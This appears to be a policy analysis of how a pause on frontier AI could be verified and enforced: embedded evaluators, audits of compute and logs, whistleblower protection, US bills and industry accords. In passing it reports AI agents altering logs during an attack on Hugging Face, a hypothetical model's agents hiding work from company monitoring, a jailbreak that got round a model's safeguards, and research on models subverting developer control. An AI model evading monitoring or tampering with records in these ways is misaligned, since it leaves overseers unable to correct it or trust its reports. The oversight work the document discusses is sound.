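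It will take years to develop a system that lets chips keep working while proving that none of them is training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied still needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate of two to five years for chip security strong enough to resist a competent state, and did not shorten it because they had seen no significant progress in the year since it was made. If serious work started now, in December 2026, the same estimate would have that security ready between late 2028 and late 2031.

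If each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe had an independent 50% chance of catching a given violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. The three that rely on people, which governments could use soonest, would miss it about 12% of the time. The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, since a state that silences whistleblowers is likely to obstruct interviews too. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat each device before any treaty depends on it.

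## Checking from inside the companies

A developer could use chips that inspectors have already counted and approved to break a pause on research or a ban on using new models to build their successors. Suppose an agreement lets a company serve customers from a site with 100,000 chips. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, so 1,000 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second need a total of 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If the chips run at a tenth of full speed, 400 of them can supply that. Those 400 are 0.4% of the site's chips, a share well within the error of any power meter. From outside, agents writing training code also look much like agents answering customers.

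Embedded evaluators could tell the difference from the company's own records and staff, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verification. In his plan, they check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

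### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. They use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

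Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes four narrower projects:

- METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
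- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Independence | Publication | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, with company laptops and internal tools | Anthropic's standard rules out equity in the company | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Non-profit; AI companies supply model access and tokens |
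| METR at OpenAI | Samples from one training run and its monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | As above |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | OpenAI pre-approves the employees they may talk to freely | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Also offers its own monitoring product |
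| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI approves the team and decides on any further access | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work progresses | Investor-backed company |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the projects don't meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the four has the scope to confirm that OpenAI had stopped training or research. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest, but it would still need access to the records described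 below.

Apollo can't publish anything based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This term would be particularly awkward in a pause, because an engineer's tip about a forbidden run might have to reach another government within days, and a dispute over publication could easily last longer than the run. Transluce can give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A pause would need a similar private channel to whoever rules on breaches, outside the company.

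Access to private documents has already changed what the public knows about Anthropic. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

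### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. The two are alike mostly in what they can see. American law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't send them away. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove its executives. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

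METR does have one advantage, because it can publish, whereas bank examiners' findings normally stay confidential.

Bank supervision also shows that examiners can be independent even when the industry funds them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded mainly by fees from those banks. The fees are compulsory, so a bank can't punish a harsh examiner by withholding them. But a bank can sometimes change regulators, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, the year before its near-collapse and sale. An AI company that chooses its own evaluators can replace them at any time.

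Even with legal powers, resident examiners have missed serious trouble. Traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 while some 65 examiners were working at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left data on the trades out of its routine reports. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had seen many of the problems and had 31 findings still open, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems.

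Evaluators checking a pause should read the original records instead of summaries the company prepares for them. Each serious finding also needs a deadline, after which it automatically goes to someone who can act on it.

### What an evaluator would check

Most of the checks could use records that developers already keep. On the first day, evaluators would list every running job, every existing model and everyone allowed to use each model. They would then check later activity against that list.

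The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Evaluators would add up the chip-hours, compare the total with the inspectors' chip counts and power readings, and open a random selection of jobs to check that the code matches the job's label. They would also look for sudden changes in how the company divides its compute. If the safety team's share triples in the week that capabilities research stops, someone may have relabeled a capabilities project as safety work.

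The 1,000 agents in the earlier example would show up in logs of model use, which can record which model handled each request and whose account sent it. Evaluators could then sample changes to the training code. If a forbidden model wrote 2% of the changes, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Evaluators would still need the logs to tell which model wrote each change.

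Interviews could uncover work that never entered the records. Suppose 20 people on a team of 200 know about a hidden project, and each has a 50% chance of admitting it if asked. Interviewing 60 people at random would give about a 96% chance of at least one admission. If only two people know, the chance falls to about 28%.

| Evidence | Clear breach | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training job records | A new job that trains a frontier model after the stop | A job with no label or no known owner |
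| Compute allocation | More capabilities research than the agreement allows | Chips that move suddenly to an exempt project |
| Model logs | Researchers using a model during its waiting period to build the next | Safety tests whose results go straight to the training team |
| Code changes | A forbidden training method that somebody has merged and run | The same method, merged but never run |
| Interviews | An order to hide or relabel work | Accounts that conflict with the logs |

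Some forbidden jobs will be accidents, especially now that AI agents can start work without a person's instruction. A sensible rule might excuse an accidental job if the company stops it at once and reports it within 24 hours of finding it, but not if such accidents keep happening. The records also need protection, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered logs. A company could send an outsider a hash of each day's logs, so that logs changed later would no longer match it. The hash wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start, so evaluators would still need the outside readings of chips and power.

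Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. Her objection is strong for the decision to end a pause, which may depend on whether a model is aligned. It is much weaker for checking compliance with the pause, because whether a computing job ran on a given day is a factual question, even if the parties still have to argue about whether it was capabilities research.

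### Where inside checks could fail

Every arrangement described here depends on the company's consent, which a company planning to cheat could withdraw. A pause agreement could treat the removal of evaluators as a breach, so that this kind of cheating would at least be public. North Korea alerted everyone when it expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002, but it still tested a bomb less than four years later. An AI developer would need far less time. A law requiring access would remove the company's right to refuse, at least within one country.

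Evaluators may also be too close to the companies they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, found the evidence inadequate, and said that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and in November it again agreed that the risk was low. It has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to shelve a model, which would be a harder test of the relationship.

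Trade secrets are a problem for both sides. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Redactions affected METR's November assessment much more, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic said it used this right to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The narrower categories for redaction announced in October might work better. However, they include model architecture, which an evaluator might need to discuss to explain why a run broke the rules.

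Companies also have to trust the evaluator's security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use a code name for it. In March, attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. Spies would have strong reason to target an organisation with teams inside several frontier developers.

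Few people can do this work, and METR already supplies evaluators to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If all of that $2 billion paid for evaluators at $1 million a year each, it would support 400 of them for the five years. Finding 400 people who understand frontier training, and whom the same companies aren't trying to hire, will probably be harder than finding the money. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standards for what evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them.

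China is the biggest gap for an international pause, since no Chinese developer appears to have announced an arrangement like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The companies METR lists as past partners in its risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) are all American-owned. China does require a security assessment before companies launch many public generative AI services, but that assessment covers a product and doesn't provide continuous access to a developer's research. The Chinese government could presumably place officials inside its AI companies, but American negotiators would have little reason to rely on their reports, just as Beijing would have little reason to rely on METR's. Each country would need evaluators whom the other had chosen, or at least accepted.

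### Protecting people who report a breach

Embedded evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, so their usefulness depends on how willing employees are to talk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews reveal an evaluator's blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't pre-approved.

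In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs. They warned that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could tell outside experts. Outsiders can't tell whether they or OpenAI are right, but uncertainty about the rules can silence people even if the firings were justified. If fear cut each person's yearly chance of reporting a secret project from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that a project known to 200 people would be exposed within a year would fall from 87% to 33%.

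Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Existing law would protect only some reports that a company had broken a pause. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who keeps the training clusters running might not qualify, and the law does not protect reports made to outside evaluators. The state's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report a violation of the law, and breaking a voluntary pause may not be illegal.

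A pause agreement should therefore require each country to protect anyone who reports a suspected breach, including contractors, and to state that embedded evaluators may lawfully receive these reports. It could also pay for good information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to penalties above $1 million, which helps compensate people who may never work in their industry again.

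Whoever receives the reports must also have a duty to investigate them. By early 2010, the Comptroller's office knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices at Wells Fargo, where employees were opening accounts without customers' permission. It did not fine the bank for those practices until 2016.

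## Giving governments the power to block a model

An embedded evaluator who finds a breach can publish it but can't order anyone to stop work. A government can if the law allows it, but in June 2026 the United States had no law written for that purpose. Anthropic proposed one on 10 June in its Advanced AI Framework. Axios wrote that day that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By early December, members of Congress had drafted two bills that go further than Anthropic's proposal.

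### Who and what the framework covers

The regulation Anthropic proposes would apply to developers that make models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

Better algorithms weaken the compute condition. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the usual formula, so a developer that trained nothing larger would fall outside the rules however much it spent. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

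The framework addresses four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and automated research and development. It includes automated research because it could speed up or amplify the other three. Anthropic recommends using the threshold for a catastrophe in California's frontier AI law, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

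The agency could act on a "significant" risk of such harm, but Anthropic doesn't say how probable the harm must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, about twenty times the threshold, yet reasonable officials could still disagree about whether that risk is significant.

### From a report to a remedy

Under the framework, a developer would publish a report on the risks its models pose at least every six months. When it released a substantially more capable model, it would also publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it was given. It would report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, then publish a review that included whether it disagreed with the report's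 main conclusions. Because companies might seek out a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required report, system card or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
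4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

It could then seek a fine or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict the use of models already deployed.

Anthropic lists several ways to limit this power and leaves legislators to choose among them. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing remedies itself. In that case, it could issue temporary orders for imminent dangers, but they would lapse unless a court upheld them. The agency might also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy through a fast court process.

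Probably the most important check would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Only the fourth violation concerns danger, and either the developer or the evaluator has to find it. METR, for example, called the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. The agency could not have acted on that review, even if government scientists had judged from the same evidence that the risk was high.

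### An invented model

Suppose the framework is law, and a company with $5 billion in AI revenue trains a model called Heron. The company published its last risk report on 1 January, the day training began.

| Date | What happens | What the company must do | What the agency can do about Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training begins, with 10²⁶ FLOP planned | Keep the weights secure and follow its own safety framework | Nothing |
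| 1 April | Training ends, and staff start using Heron to write code for its successor | Cover Heron in the next risk report if it is substantially riskier than the models on sale | Nothing |
| 10 May | Heron's agents hide some of their work from the company's monitoring, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Report the incident within 15 days of discovering it | Read the report, or seek a fine if none arrives |
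| 1 July | The next risk report comes out and calls the risk low | Give an evaluator access to Heron | Nothing yet |
| 1 August | The evaluator writes that it had four days with Heron, too few for a proper review | Arrange a longer evaluation | Ask a court to bar further deployments |
| 1 September | The planned release date | Hold Heron back | Keep the ban in force until the company corrects the violation |

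In the longer evaluation, the evaluator finds that Heron can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen despite its safeguards. This is the fourth kind of violation, so the ban continues until the company fixes the safeguards. The public never gets access to the dangerous version, which is what Anthropic designed the framework to ensure.

But the agency gains power over Heron's release only on 1 August, seven months after training began and four months after staff put the model to work on its successor. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the company may by then have a model that can handle tasks twice as long as Heron can. The ban doesn't stop the company from training the successor or using Heron's agents to work on it.

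A ban on releases slows development indirectly, because a company that can't sell a model has less money for the next one. But a well-funded company could keep developing models for a long time.

### The months before release

The danger described in the 4 June essay would arise in those months, because Heron could pass its alignment faults on to its successor before anyone outside the company had used either model.

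Anthropic partly allowed for this. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and risk reports have to cover internal use. But the remedies mention only deployment. An agency could argue, and a court might agree, that a model is "already deployed" once staff use it, since Anthropic writes of models a developer "deploys internally". That argument can't apply to a model still in training, because nobody has deployed it yet.

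The fourth violation also comes too late for models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If an evaluator had later found the model dangerous "as deployed", an order to restrict access would have been nearly useless, because people all over the world already had copies.

Amodei modelled the proposals on the Federal Aviation Administration, but the FAA gets involved earlier. An American manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a new type of aircraft, even for a test flight. The framework does not require the closest equivalent for AI, which would be permission before a company's own staff use a powerful new model.

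He also compares the most powerful future AI to weaponisable nuclear material, which would justify broader government powers. American law requires a licence just to possess such material and a permit to build a reactor. By analogy, a government could control a model as soon as its weights existed, or require a permit before training began.

Neither the essay's footnotes nor its section on geopolitics mentions a pause. The closest proposal is that allied democracies coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks so that companies face compatible standards. Amodei did not ask for government power over internal training and deployment until November.

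The EU's AI Act, which also uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, has a similar gap. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But that power applies to the European market, so a developer in California could keep using a model internally even if it could not sell it in the EU.

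### The June withdrawal

While Anthropic was proposing a new law, the US government was already using existing laws. Early in June, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order divided testing among several national security organisations, including the National Security Agency. It did not give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that had been evaluating AI models. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

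The order set up a voluntary framework that gave the government an early look at a model but no power to block its release. Export controls soon gave it something close to that power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the company announced that the government had ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. It withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July.

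The reported cause was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could get Fable to help with hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged the version without those safeguards too dangerous for general release, so the government had a reason to worry if a jailbreak could easily remove them.

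The government's concern may well have been justified, but export controls were a poor way to address it. They regulate who receives a technology, and showing it to a foreigner inside the United States has long counted as an export. But an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order protected the public from American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't separate its customers by nationality.

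There was also no agreed standard for how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, so neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell what would keep a model on the market. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so Anthropic had few ways to contest the order.

The order had two advantages over Anthropic's framework. It took effect three days after the release, whereas under the framework the Amazon researchers' discovery would not have been a violation until the company or its evaluator confirmed that it made the risk significant. The order also applied within the company, covering Anthropic's foreign staff. A government with this power could enforce a pause at home very quickly, but a foreign government would have little reason to rely on a power that officials can use or drop without a published test.

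### Anthropic's October draft

In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But the June framework defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", while the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and *imminent*. That test is much harder to meet for loss of control, which might develop over several generations of models without ever looking imminent.

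Under Anthropic's bill, as *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes it, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

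Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay the evaluators who assessed them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The bill probably didn't meet that condition, because its evaluators would have been self-certified.

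Hashim did credit the draft with good security rules and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research. He thought it clearly came from a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That is understandable after June, but the protections would also have covered every other developer, including careless ones.

After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He added, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

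### The bills in Congress

Congress had been working on its own versions since the summer:

- On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and several colleagues proposed the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and duties that increase with the size of the developer.
- A separate bill that week, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu, would have made companies build a "kill switch". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could have ordered them to shut down a model in certain emergencies.
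- In September, Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Anthropic's June framework and Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

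| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over release | Power over training or capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Independent evaluators | Fines and bans after one of four violations | None |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | The government can block a release | The government can also block training and internal use, impose a waiting period and set the pace |
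| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No pacing power |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | No pacing power |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | CAISI can require limits on growth and a minimum of human oversight |

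Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff compared inaction on AI to Congress's failure to regulate social media and praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies. But a licence for release would leave the same gap as the framework, because a developer could keep training and using a model it had no permission to release.

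Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses pacing and recursive self-improvement. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to frontier model development, which could include computing power. It could also require enough human oversight to amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

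If CAISI set the permitted growth at zero, that would be close to a pause within the United States. But the wording appears to have the companies specify the limits, so much depends on whether CAISI could reject a limit that was too generous. Someone would also have to measure growth in capabilities, which is difficult.

The bill's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, so even if the bill became law in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would by then be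 about 23 times what it was when the bill became law.

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic?

Axios predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of this because it supports regulation.

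The framework would place no obligations on small start-ups, but its rules might still hurt companies just above the threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. A company nearing the threshold might sell itself to a larger rival instead of paying for a compliance department. Still, training a frontier model costs far more than $20 million, so the rules are unlikely to be the main barrier to newcomers.

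Rules that are too weak could benefit a leading company just as much, and the October draft is better evidence of that kind of capture. It would have made Anthropic's models harder for the government to stop and overridden stricter state laws. Karpf, who objects to the company leading the race designing its own regulation, notes that it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. With so much money involved, legislators should treat Anthropic's drafts as they would any other company's, and have people with no stake in AI companies write the rules on evidence and appeals.

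### Could a president misuse the power?

A government that can block models could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. The framework limits this risk by letting the agency act only on four kinds of danger and four violations, and by letting courts review its actions. These limits would have helped Anthropic in June, but each one slows the response to a real danger or narrows the evidence the agency can use.

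The default outcome when officials do nothing matters as much as any of these limits. The framework lets a model go on sale unless the agency acts in time, but a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's keeps it off the market until the government approves it, so an official could punish a company just by not answering. A deadline would help. The regulator might have 30 days to approve a model or give specific written reasons for refusing, and a court another 30 to rule on an appeal, with the model unreleased in the meantime. A two-month delay would be serious for a frontier developer but not ruinous.

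### Do regulators know enough?

Amodei himself raised the third objection, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated tradeoffs and that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The framework deals with this by having evaluators gather the evidence, so the agency mostly has to check their work. That is sensible while the agency is new, but it could become a weakness later, because an agency that may act only on other people's findings has little reason to hire its own experts. Anthropic does say that a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do them inside the companies from the start, though the government would face the same shortage of qualified people as everyone else.

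A regulator with enough knowledge and legal power may still act too late, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the plane's safety certification on the agency's behalf. After one of the planes crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people, and the FAA grounded the planes three days later, after China and the European Union had already done so. An AI law could guard against such delays by automatically blocking any model that is found to be seriously dangerous, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons before it lifts the block.

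## Getting rival companies and countries to agree

Even the strongest American bill would bind only developers subject to American law. An international pause also needs rival companies and at least one rival government to agree, and in June 2026 hardly any of them wanted to.

### How the companies responded

Quartz (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic published the essay, Clark described himself to CNN as driving a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal". OpenAI answered that democratic governments must set the rules. That is a reasonable view of who has the authority, but it left OpenAI free to carry on until a government acted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reports that White House officials and others in the industry accused Anthropic of exaggerating the worst cases to slow its rivals. American officials and executives had also argued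 repeatedly that any slowdown could give China a decisive advantage.

By September the tone had changed. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, then publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and other companies of "gambling with our lives". Karpf notes that when Amodei called for pacing, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably.

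On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

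| Text | Who signed | What they promised to do | Terms on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | 1,386 employees of frontier companies | Nothing; they asked the US government to act | A request for an international effort to build the tools for pacing |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) | Amodei, for Anthropic | Let embedded evaluators into Anthropic | A plan for limits that companies and governments would agree later |
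| White House accord (September) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up the four layers and meet regularly to agree safety standards | None |

The accord is the only one of these texts that rival companies signed as companies, and it does not limit how fast any of them may develop AI. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already had several of its measures in place. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

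The accord's main weakness as a model for a pause is that the outside auditor reports to the company's own board, so Google would not learn whether Meta had kept its word. The arrangement is also weaker than the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted, because the auditor need not work inside the company. But the signatories did accept outside checks on their work, and they left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Nvidia's signature could also be useful, because a pause would need the help of the company that designs most of the chips.

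### Why competition law gets in the way

Rivals could discuss a pause at the regular meetings under the accord, but their lawyers will probably keep it off the agenda. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are particularly hard on agreements to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, that would be close to a literal agreement to produce less. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September plan.

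Antitrust regulators have taken action against companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled by promising not to. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly covers agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology.

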